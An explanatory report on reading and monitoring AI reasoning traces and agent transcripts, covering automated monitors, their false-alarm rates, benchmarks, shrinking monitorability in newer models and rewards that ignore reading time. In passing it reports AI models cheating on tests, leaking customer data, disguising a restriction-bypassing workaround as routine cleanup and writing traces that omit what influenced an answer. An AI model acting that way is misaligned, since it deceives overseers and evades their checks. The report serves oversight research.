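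The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says that reading transcripts by hand can take too long, and that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. It built an AI tool to search its past test records, and people then confirmed each case of successful cheating that the tool reported. This check protects CAISI from accusing a model because of a false alarm, but it can't show how many cases the tool missed. To estimate that, people would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts in which the tool found nothing. If they read 30 and found no cheating, almost a tenth of the rest could still contain it.

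## Can automated monitors do the reading instead?

Automated monitors can do most of the reading, but many of them become less accurate as traces get longer. In a 2026 test of six general-purpose models on agent runs, even the best found the first mistake less than a third of the time. People still have to read the traces that a monitor flags, as well as some that it passes, to find out what it misses.

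### Whole, in chunks or step by step

A monitor typically gives the text a score, such as the probability that it contains an error, and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms.

A monitor that reads a whole trace at once can compare the end with the beginning, but only if the trace fits in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at one time. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor with a 128,000-token window so that long agent runs would fit. A Vending-Bench run of 20 million tokens would be more than 150 times as long as that window. Monitors can also miss problems in text that fits. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools, found that models overlook factual errors and broken rules, especially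 small ones in long texts.

A monitor that reads in chunks can get through a record of any length, but it may never see two related passages together. Suppose a user tells an agent on page 2 not to delete anything from a folder, and the agent empties the folder on page 60. Page 60 alone looks like routine tidying. A running summary carried from chunk to chunk would help only if it mentioned the instruction.

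OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem with checking an agent's actions one at a time. Each action can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user wouldn't have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the entire run.

A step-by-step monitor reads the trace up to the current step but nothing after it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines this monitor as estimating the probability of an error in the trace so far, and treats the first step it flags as the faulty one. Such a monitor can stop an agent before it does harm, but every step it checks is another chance for a false alarm.

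### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a share f of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent of each other. For a sound trace with n steps:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per step, a monitor would flag 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%, of sound 200-step traces.

| False alarms per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
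|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

To flag no more than 5% of sound 200-step traces, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one step in 3,900. A high enough threshold would achieve this, but the monitor would miss more real errors. The formula probably overstates the problem somewhat, because a monitor that wrongly flags one step is likely to flag related steps in the same trace, which would concentrate its false alarms in fewer traces.

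Yeadon and colleagues tested eight monitors on 237 AI solutions to hard physics problems. When Claude Fable 5 read them step by step, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the sound solutions, while DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82%. The faulty solutions typically had 10 to 13 steps. If the sound ones had about ten, Fable 5's false-alarm rate was roughly 0.3% per step, and at that rate it would wrongly flag about half of sound 200-step traces.

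Monitors did slightly better when they saw the whole solution. Yeadon and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, so guessing scores 50%. The monitors averaged 63.7% with whole solutions and 61.4% step by step. False alarms accumulating across steps can't be the only problem, though, because DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged even more of the sound solutions (92%) when it read them whole. The step-by-step monitors also couldn't see how a solution ended, which may have made errors harder to recognize.

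### Finding errors in longer traces

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, an early benchmark for this task built from 1,236 reasoning traces. The traces averaged 4,418 tokens, or about 14 minutes of reading. People with advanced degrees marked the faulty sections. The best monitor, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections on average, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Its score combining the two measures was 40.8%.

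Models that read whole traces did markedly worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on those of 1,000 to 3,000. The performance of specialized models that scored one section at a time varied less with length, but the best of them had a combined score of only 29.2%. He et al. had these models flag a section as faulty if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, that would flag about one section in six, however many were really faulty.

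The section scores could still save a person time. The five sections the best scorer rated lowest in each trace included 83% of the faulty ones, counting at most five faulty sections per trace. The average trace had 16 sections, so a reader could find most of the errors by reading about a third of the trace.

Length was still a problem for newer monitors in 2026. On the longest quarter of the runs in *AgentProcessBench*, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 22 percentage points at finding the first error, but by only 4 to 13 points at judging individual steps. The strongest models generally lost less accuracy than small open ones, and a Gemini model was more stable when it reasoned before answering.

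Rahman and colleagues published the most demanding of these tests, TRAVERSE, in September 2026. It contains 1,423 agent runs, some as long as 200 steps, with mistakes that the agents made naturally. Of the six monitors tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the best identified the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of runs where agents operated a computer. Accuracy fell as runs got longer. The monitors were better at detecting whether a run had failed, but each either flagged too many successful runs or missed too many failed ones.

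OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which might score higher. The test is also strict, since flagging the step after the mistake doesn't count as an exact match, even though it could save a reviewer a lot of searching. Vague labels probably don't explain much of the low accuracy, because two people working independently agreed well on where the first mistake was (0.73, where 1 is complete agreement).

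A monitor can't read only the end of a run and skip the middle, because the last step looked correct in 84% of the failed software and computer runs. Errors also tend to cluster. In software runs, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one, so it is easier to notice that something is wrong than to find where it started.

Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on 1,904 labelled runs, and it located the first mistake in a run more accurately than much larger general-purpose models. It also worked on scientific tasks it hadn't been trained on. Using Scout to choose among several attempts at each task raised an agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer use, from 81.8% to 90.2%.

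Most steps in a long run are correct, so a monitor in training can score well by approving everything. To prevent this, the researchers scored Scout by multiplying the share of correct steps it approved by the share of wrong steps it caught, so it scored zero if it approved every step of a failed run.

### Two monitors that failed on long sessions

Average results can hide large differences between monitors. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested whether seven models could tell when an assistant had leaked another customer's data. A single session couldn't reveal a leak, because a leaked value could look just like the right one. Xu therefore gave each monitor two runs of the same request, changing the other customer's data between them, and told it to block the session if the assistant's answer changed.

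Two of the seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, losing up to 39 percentage points between 2 and 64 turns. Their short-session scores didn't predict this drop. The other five stayed about as accurate or improved by up to 9 points, so none of the seven showed the smooth decline seen in the average.

The two models that failed, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, are older, and the sessions were artificial, so two-sevenths of current monitors wouldn't necessarily fail in this way. The result still shows why developers should test a monitor on records as long as those it will have to read.

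Better instructions can also make monitors much more accurate. In a related test on short exchanges, the leaked value was sometimes the wrong kind of thing, such as a blood type in place of an address. When every leak was of this kind, monitors averaged 58.9% balanced accuracy. The average rose to 83.8% after Xu added a rule telling monitors to check whether the value suited the question.

### Does it help to know the right answer?

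A monitor given the right answer can detect many failures without following the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues showed this by testing monitors on the same physics solutions with and without access to the correct final answer. Access to the answer raised average balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%, but monitors still found the exact first error in only 38% of faulty solutions, up from 26%.

Nearly all the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where monitors flagged 30 percentage points more. Among the 24 solutions with the right answer but a faulty step, they flagged 8 points fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. A program that compared only the final answers would have had a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, better than the monitors' average.

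The researchers then told seven of the monitors that the wrong answers in 82 faulty solutions were correct. The share of these solutions that the monitors flagged was 39 percentage points lower than when they had no reference answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had previously found the exact error unaided, but the monitors now passed the solution in 98 of those cases. Mistakes in answer keys aren't rare. Of the 99 benchmark questions the researchers examined closely, 16 had a wrong or physically flawed reference answer.

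For most work that people give to agents, nobody has a trusted answer in advance, so the test in which the monitors weren't given an answer is a better guide to how they would perform in use. Fable 5 did best on that test, flagging 73% of the faulty solutions and 4% of the sound ones. Three of the eight monitors were close to chance.

Longer traces can make misconduct easier to detect, as OpenAI found with its own models. But a monitor that reads everything also has to be affordable, so *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) concentrated on models costing less than $10 per million output tokens. It found that they missed from under 10% to about 70% of the misbehaviour, depending on the model. Some rarely raised false alarms, while two Llama models flagged a lot of harmless text.

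### What people still have to read

Suppose a company's models write 100,000 traces a day, a monitor flags 0.1% of them, and each flagged trace takes 18 minutes to read:

100,000 × 0.001 × 18 / 60 = 30 hours of reading a day

That is nearly four people's full-time work, though the monitor has cut the reading to a thousandth of the 30,000 hours needed to read everything. If the 100 alerts were for agent transcripts of the average length in *Interlock*, reading them all would take about 440 hours.

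Even a good monitor could raise mostly false alerts. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 traces contain misconduct, and the monitor catches eight of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would raise about 108 alerts, 100 of them false. Even 0.1% is an ambitious target. At Fable 5's false-alarm rate on physics solutions, reviewers would get about 3,900 false alerts a day, which would take 1,170 hours to read.

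Reviewers could save time by opening only the passage the monitor points to, but they would usually miss where the problem started, given the accuracy Rahman and colleagues measured.

### From an alert to a person

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI put several automated monitoring stages between its agents and its staff. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, simple classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and its use of tools. This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate text.

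The automated investigators are necessary because a classifier that checks every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged one token in a million, and its mistakes were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of million-token runs.

OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity reaching the system, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The most serious alerts page staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A person can read about 9,500 tokens in 30 minutes, or 11% of the average transcript in *Interlock*, so staff will often have to rely on the automated investigators' findings. It therefore makes sense to pause by default, but false alarms can then interrupt work as well as take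 up reading time.

OpenAI gave users part of this job for the long-running model it described in July 2026. The monitor can pause a session and ask the user to look more closely, and the user can continue if the alert was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt users less often.

Anthropic's staff have a much shorter list of runs to read. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of the same name, describes a filter that removes false positives and leaves about 50 agent runs a week for researchers to review. If those runs were as long as the average in *Interlock*, reading them in full would still take more than five people working full time.

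The list is short partly because Anthropic's monitors don't read everything. They covered all the reasoning from common agent tools but only 0.02% of some other internal traffic. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic it sampled at 0.2%.

Monitors can save people a lot of reading when old records need to be searched. When Anthropic discovered that its biological-weapons filters had been off for contractors, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed in about 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. All but 62 came from deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in those 62.

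In another search, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that agents had reached the internet. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass picked out. A person spending 18 minutes on each would have needed nearly 1,400 working years. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. An earlier scan had left out the set of transcripts containing one of them, and Anthropic noticed the omission only while gathering records to share with METR.

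Some work still waits for human review. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had resumed most of its training after a pause, but that some high-risk training environments would stay closed until people had reviewed them.

### Who checks the monitor?

Stronger monitors will probably reduce the daily reading. Fable 5 was much more accurate than most of the monitors Yeadon and colleagues tested, and Scout shows that training on long runs can help even a small model. If fewer false alarms cut the flag rate in the example from 0.1% to 0.01%, the reading would fall from 30 hours to three.

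As with CAISI's search tool, checking the alerts reveals false alarms but not missed errors, so people also have to sample the traces that the monitor passed. They would need to read about 3,000 of these traces and find no misconduct to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contains any. At 18 minutes each, that would take 900 hours. A company would have to repeat the check when it changed the monitor or gave its agents a new kind of work.

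Testing a monitor takes less work when the errors in the traces are already known, but someone has to identify them first. Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with labels that two AI models produced by debating each solution. When both methods found an error in a solution, they marked the same step as the first error only 51% of the time. Planting errors avoids this disagreement but may make the test too easy.

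Using more models to check the test is risky too, as the analysis agents' mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation suggest. Xu asked two leading models to check an early version of the data-leak test, and both approved all 40 scenarios. But a simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could often guess correctly without understanding the session. Fixing the flaw overturned three of Xu's findings.

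## Does a shorter trace make checking easier?

A shorter trace is easier to check if the model has stopped repeating itself, but harder if it has left out steps that the checker needs. Models write a lot of text after they already have the answer, but when researchers tested how much a strong model's trace helped a weaker one, longer traces generally helped more. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model had become harder to monitor, mostly because its traces were shorter and left out evidence.

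### Text that nobody needs

Researchers at ByteDance reported in early 2026 that more than half of the correct answers they examined had redundant steps after the first correct solution. In one example, the model reached the answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. A reader would need three minutes to read the whole trace and would spend nearly half of that time on the text after the answer.

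A person checking the trace doesn't yet know that the first solution is right, so a second one can be useful. If the model solves the problem by a different method and gets the same result, that is some evidence for the answer. Repeating the same steps is much weaker evidence, because the model may repeat the same mistake.

Failed attempts also make traces longer. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, had ten models answer about 500 maths and science questions 16 times each. They compared only traces for the same question, because hard questions lead to both longer traces and more wrong answers, which could make length look harmful when it isn't. For most models, the shorter traces were more often right. The pattern was clearest on hard maths questions, but some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces on easier ones.

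To find out why, Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a diagram and mark the steps that belonged to attempts the model later gave up. They then calculated:

failed-step fraction = steps in abandoned attempts / all steps

If a trace has 20 steps and the model abandons 6 of them, the fraction of abandoned steps is 30%. A high fraction predicted wrong answers more consistently than length did, and this held for all ten models in both subjects. Models also tended to be wrong more often when they reviewed their earlier work more, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more maths questions right when it did so.

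Feng and colleagues then tested whether failed attempts cause wrong answers. They generated 64 traces for each problem and picked the one with the lowest failed-step fraction, which improved accuracy on the 2025 AIME by up to 10%. In a second experiment, they deleted failed attempts from incorrect traces, and accuracy rose substantially. The second result is better evidence of a cause, because picking a trace doesn't change the reasoning in it. It suggests that a mistake already written in a trace continues to affect the model's later reasoning.

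A company could use this measure to save its readers time by generating several traces and showing only the one with the fewest failed steps. Someone would still have to check that trace. The measure counts a step as failed only if the model abandoned it, so a trace with no failed steps can still reach a wrong answer. Safety reviewers might also want to see the failed attempts, because they look for passages where an agent tried to get around a restriction and then gave up.

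### How much a trace helps a weaker reader

The reader of a trace often knows less about the problem than the model that wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues simulated this by giving traces from their 12 open models to two much smaller models, with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters.

The 12 models wrote 84,396 traces, each writing one for every problem in three sets. To compare them fairly, the researchers used only problems that all 12 had solved. They divided each trace into sentences and gave small models the problem and the first few sentences. Each small model continued the reasoning for up to 1,024 tokens and gave an answer. The researchers repeated this with three more sentences each time, until the small models had received the whole trace. The trace's score, called transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy across all these portions.

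Suppose the small models answer correctly 20% of the time after seeing a quarter of a trace, 40% after half, 70% after three quarters and 95% after all of it. The average is 56%. Another trace that gives 10%, 10%, 10% and 95% averages only 31%. Both traces lead to the answer, but the first has a higher average because it helps the small models more before they reach the end.

| Model | Problems solved | Rank for short traces | Rank for helping small models |
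|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 (tied) | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

Longer traces generally helped the small models more, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be a perfect relationship). More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, but that relationship was weaker (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but ranked 11th for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 did well on both measures.

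Long traces had an advantage in this test because the researchers compared equal percentages of each trace, not equal amounts of text. The first 10% of an average OpenReasoning trace is about 570 tokens, nearly as long as an entire average trace from Gemma-3-12B. The ranking stayed fairly similar after the researchers adjusted for length (a correlation of 0.73 with the original), so the content of the traces mattered too. It also stayed similar when they cut off each trace just before the correct answer first appeared. But the test doesn't measure how much a trace helps per minute of reading.

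Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether traces that help a small model solve a problem are easier for it to check. They used small models as monitors, asking them whether complete traces, some of them wrong, were correct. In mathematics, the monitors raised fewer false alarms on models whose traces had scored well for helpfulness. The correlation was 0.90 for errors the researchers had planted and 0.87 for natural errors, though the second figure fell to 0.48 after they adjusted for length. On natural errors, the monitors' combined score for catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms was 0.85 out of 1 for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B's.

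The results were weaker in other subjects. On law-school logic problems with planted errors, more helpful traces reduced false alarms but didn't help the monitors catch more errors. On graduate-level science, there was no benefit after adjusting for length. Roytburg and colleagues think this is because small models lack the necessary facts. A small model can redo a line of arithmetic, but, like a person without a chemistry degree, it can't tell from a detailed explanation whether a claim about a chemical is true.

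These results are compatible with monitors making more mistakes on very long input, since a trace can be too short to contain the information required for checking or too long for the monitor to process reliably.

Roytburg and colleagues didn't test human readers, who, unlike a small model, might stop halfway through an 18-minute trace. The closest human evidence is Palod and colleagues' tentative finding that raw traces help most with problems that readers can't solve themselves.

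### Easy to read but incomplete

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score traces from 0 to 4 on legibility and, separately, on coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. The two scores help explain how a short trace can be pleasant to read but hard to check.

Their examples use a right triangle with short sides of 3 and 4, where the question is the length of the longest side:

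| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full working, naming Pythagoras' theorem | 4 | 4 |
| The same sums without the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" | 4 | 2 |
| Full working in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |

The third trace is clear, but it leaves out the step that produced the 25, so the reader has to work it out. Translating or rewording a trace can't restore a missing step. The German trace includes all its steps but is unreadable to someone who doesn't know German, and a translator could fix that.

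Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their scoring by damaging real traces. Deleting an important step lowered the coverage score but often left the legibility score unchanged. Someone who asks readers only whether a trace is easy to follow could therefore miss that part of the reasoning is gone.

The researchers then scored five models from 2025 on hard problems that the models had answered correctly. Every model scored above 97% for legibility and above 95% for coverage. But the scores came from an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may be able to follow traces that people can't. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% for legibility, but people in Bhambri and colleagues' experiment found its traces harder to follow than summaries.

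A capable judge can also fill in a missing step without noticing, so how complete a trace is depends partly on who is reading it. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's abilities affect which steps a model can skip and still get full marks. GPT-OSS-120B scored 97% for coverage, but its traces were among the least useful to the small models in the transfer test.

Neither score penalizes length. Emmons and colleagues wanted to know whether the necessary reasoning was present and understandable, so a trace that took an hour to read could still get full marks.

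### Models that write less down

Newer models may not need to write down all their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from Astra's reasoning traces compared with earlier models.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra carried out a task, and a monitor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read its trace and answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, the researchers had added a hint to the task, and the monitor had to decide whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor had to identify the steps Astra had taken or predict something about the result, such as whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. OpenAI then compared the monitor's answers with what had happened.

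Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter traces that omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also wrote empty or nearly empty traces more often than Sol. When OpenAI compared the two models' longer traces at matching lengths, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments.

Length didn't explain everything, though. In one set of health questions, OpenAI changed the task in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but even Astra's longer traces gave reasons that looked independent of the change. A longer trace doesn't help if it leaves out what influenced the answer. In coding tasks designed to be impossible, Astra's traces often included a workaround but made it look harmless by describing it as ordinary code cleanup. Sol's traces were more likely to describe the workaround openly as bypassing a restriction.

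OpenAI also reports that Astra is more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. Reviewers may therefore have less misconduct to find, but they are less likely to find it in the trace. Monitors did better with Astra than with Sol when they saw only the actions, but generally did worse when they saw both the actions and the trace.

Astra can also do more without a trace. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text, it could still do many tasks that earlier models couldn't, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. OpenAI notes that AISI's tests suggest a roughly tenfold increase in the length of task a model can do without written reasoning. A developer could ask a model that was merely being brief to write more, but if the model no longer needs the text, whatever it writes on request may have little to do with how it reached the answer.

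OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, that the results showed the importance of developing ways to audit models without relying on their traces.

Two months later, OpenAI published a study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It measured how much models could do without a trace and how well they could control what their traces looked like. Models that were better at predicting text before their later training, measured as lower perplexity, could do more without a trace. Some changes to the models' architecture also increased what they could do without one. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor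 through their traces as they become more intelligent.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathered further evidence that better text prediction reliably lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. Developers want better text prediction because it makes models more capable in general. Traces could therefore become less complete even if no developer tries to shorten them.

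Developers could accept longer traces in exchange for better monitoring. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that a smaller model working at higher effort could match a larger model's abilities while being easier to monitor, though it would need more compute. People would also have more to read.

### Fewer words, but harder ones

A model can also keep every step and use fewer words for each. The evidence on how this affects readers comes from ordinary AI writing, not from reasoning traces.

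In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) searched chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier, for features that earlier research had linked to difficult reading. These include long strings of nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), and inanimate things doing what normally only living things do ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail").

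All nine models used more unusual word combinations than human writers did, and more verbs that didn't suit their subjects. Clark and colleagues also translated the AI text into Japanese and back to see whether the same content could be worded more plainly, and most of the difficult features became rarer. But machine translation makes any writing more conventional, so the comparison with human writers is stronger evidence that AI models write unusually.

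Clark and colleagues suspect that models learn dense wording when training rewards correct answers and short outputs but not clear communication. A small experiment with a length penalty supported part of this explanation. Newer models aren't necessarily worse, since Claude Opus 5.5 used less of this dense wording than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons. The researchers didn't measure how long people took to read the text.

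Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, estimated reading times with a model trained on recordings of people's eye movements. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles while keeping all the facts. The new versions had 2.7% fewer words on average, but the predicted time per word was 1.6% higher. Predicted reading time therefore fell by only 1.2%, less than half the drop in word count. The articles that Terra shortened most tended to have the largest increases in time per word.

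These differences are small, about a second and a half on a two-minute article. They are also predictions, and the model's typical error on a passage was about 8%, several times larger than the effect. Errors in both directions could cancel out over 496 pairs of articles, but a consistent error on AI writing would not.

The same reasoning applies to larger cuts. If a model removes a share c of the words and each remaining word takes a share d longer to read:

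new reading time = old reading time × (1 − c) × (1 + d)

If a trace loses half its words and each remaining word takes 30% longer to read, reading time falls by 35%. The saving disappears only if each remaining word takes twice as long. The classroom tests in Brysbaert's review suggest that this can happen with very dense text.

### Three ways to shorten a trace

The cyclist trace from the start of this report shows how removing repetition, compressing the wording and leaving reasoning unwritten affect a checker. The reading times assume 238 words a minute.

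| What the model cuts | What is left | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The original trace | 101 | 25 seconds |
| The false start and the recheck | The rider spends longer going up than coming down, so the two speeds shouldn't count equally. Say the road is 30 km long. Going up takes 3 hours and coming down takes 1 hour. That's 60 km in 4 hours, or 15 km/h. | 43 | 11 seconds |
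| Wording as well | Longer up than down, so unequal weights. Road 30 km: up 3 h, down 1 h. 60 km / 4 h = 15 km/h. | 24 | 6 seconds |
| All the reasoning | 15 km/h. | 2 | Under a second |

Removing the repetition more than halves the reading time and keeps every step of the solution. But it also removes the second road length, which showed that the answer didn't depend on choosing 30 km. To confirm that, a checker now has to try another length.

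Compressing the wording nearly halves the estimated reading time again, to six seconds. A reader can still check every step, but first has to work out what "unequal weights" means. The estimate is probably too low for most people, because they will spend some of the time saved on understanding the text.

Omitting the reasoning saves almost all the reading time, but then the only way to check the answer is to solve the problem. That takes a minute or two for the cyclist problem, but a hard physics problem could take an expert a day. If the question is why an agent sent a message to the wrong person, the checker may be unable to reconstruct the reason.

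Astra's lower token use on coding tasks could mean less repetition, denser wording or more unwritten reasoning, and the token count alone doesn't show which. A developer could test whether a weaker model given the shorter traces still reaches the right answer, or plant a hint and test whether a monitor can still tell that it influenced the model. If the model had cut only repetition, neither result should get much worse. In OpenAI's tests, monitors did get worse at detecting such influences, so at least some of the text missing from Astra's traces was evidence that a checker needed.

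## Why do preference rewards leave out the reader's time?

Preference rewards are learned from raters' choices between answers. Raters usually don't see the traces behind those answers, so the rewards can't reflect the time it takes to read them. Showing raters the traces wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because raters skim, may mistake length for thoroughness, and aren't the people who will read the traces later.

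### How a model learns a preference reward

Call the prompt x, the trace z and the answer y. To collect preference data, a developer takes two answers to the same prompt, y1 and y2, and asks a rater which is better. After gathering thousands of these choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r(x, y) that predicts them. The usual way to turn scores into predictions is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

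P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The predicted chance that a rater chooses y1 is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if y1 scores one point higher, and 95% if it scores three points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The developer then trains the original model to write answers that score highly.

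The trace z doesn't appear in this formula. If two models reach the same answer y through different traces, the difference in their rewards is

r(x, y) − r(x, y) = 0

and this is true however long either trace is.

Training still affects the traces, because a model's trace influences its answer. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) describes a training method that relies on this influence. A small Llama model wrote eight outputs for each prompt, each with a "thought" followed by a response. A judge model scored only the responses. The researchers then trained the Llama model to prefer the output with the best-scoring response, including its thought, over the output with the worst-scoring response.

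Over four rounds, the thoughts shrank by 61% with one set of instructions and 30% with another, although the score didn't reward short thoughts. So when the reward ignores length, traces drift towards whatever length is associated with good answers, which isn't always longer. These thoughts were short to begin with, at roughly 800 and 2,200 characters, and few of the prompts involved maths.

A verifiable reward has the same gap, and on maths and code the drift went the other way. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek describes how it trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with a simple rule:

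reward = accuracy + format

The accuracy part of R1-Zero's reward checks the final answer or tests the code, and the format part checks that the reasoning sits between the right markers. Within the output limit, neither part depends on the trace's length. DeepSeek set that limit at 32,768 tokens at first and later at 65,536, which would take about 1.7 and 3.4 hours to read. During training, R1-Zero's traces grew steadily, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

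DeepSeek's later training of R1 shows that developers can base rewards on the trace. R1-Zero had mixed languages in its traces, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This made the traces more readable but slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek also used a safety reward model that read the whole output, including the trace. For helpfulness, DeepSeek scored only the reply to the user, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. None of these rewards counted reading time, so a trace written entirely in English would get the same language score at any length.

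### Sixteen minutes or five cents

Suppose two models give the same correct answer, one after a trace of 600 tokens and the other after 5,700. Those are close to the shortest and longest average trace lengths among the 12 models that Roytburg and colleagues compared.

| | 600 tokens | 5,700 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward | r(x, y) | r(x, y) | 0 |
| Verifiable reward | Full marks | Full marks | 0 |
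| Time to read the trace | 1.9 min | 18 min | 16 min |
| Value of that time at $60 an hour | $1.89 | $17.96 | $16.07 |
| Price of the tokens at $10 per million | $0.006 | $0.057 | $0.051 |

For someone who reads the whole trace, the extra reading costs about 300 times as much as the extra tokens. The two costs would be equal only if tokens cost about $3,150 per million. At Claude Fable 5's listed price of $50 per million, the extra tokens cost 26 cents.

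The zeros in the table follow from the definitions of the rewards. The minutes come from Brysbaert's measurements of reading speed, while the hourly rate and the $10 token price are illustrative. Checking the trace would take longer than reading it, which would widen the gap.

### Leaving the trace out on purpose

Some developers don't train the trace on raters' opinions, so that they can still monitor it. In its explanation of o1, which Willison quotes, OpenAI ruled out training "policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought. This policy also excludes any user preference for shorter traces.

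The separation can fail by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought) describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's traces to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic didn't notice it for a long time. The reward could depend on z in those episodes, though it didn't necessarily account for reading time. Redwood worries that the model may have learned to write traces that look good.

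Redwood suggests testing for this kind of error by changing only the trace and seeing whether the reward changes. It also suggests looking through 100 random examples of what the reward function received. With 8% of traces exposed, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one exposed trace (1 − 0.92^100, or 99.98%).

Even a reward that depends only on the answer may shape the style of the trace. Greenblatt guesses that this happens with Anthropic's models because they don't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering. If he is right, pressure for longer or shorter answers could also make traces longer or shorter.

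### Raters who see the trace may not read it

Raters don't finish even short answers. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people choose the more helpful of two answers. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. The researchers blurred the text except where a person pointed the mouse, so they could record what each person read.

The answers averaged about 136 words, or half a minute of reading, yet people paused on only 55% of the words. Some of this wasn't skimming, since readers normally pass quickly over words like "a" and "the". But the skipped words were mostly near the end, especially in the answer people rejected, so many people evidently decided before they finished reading.

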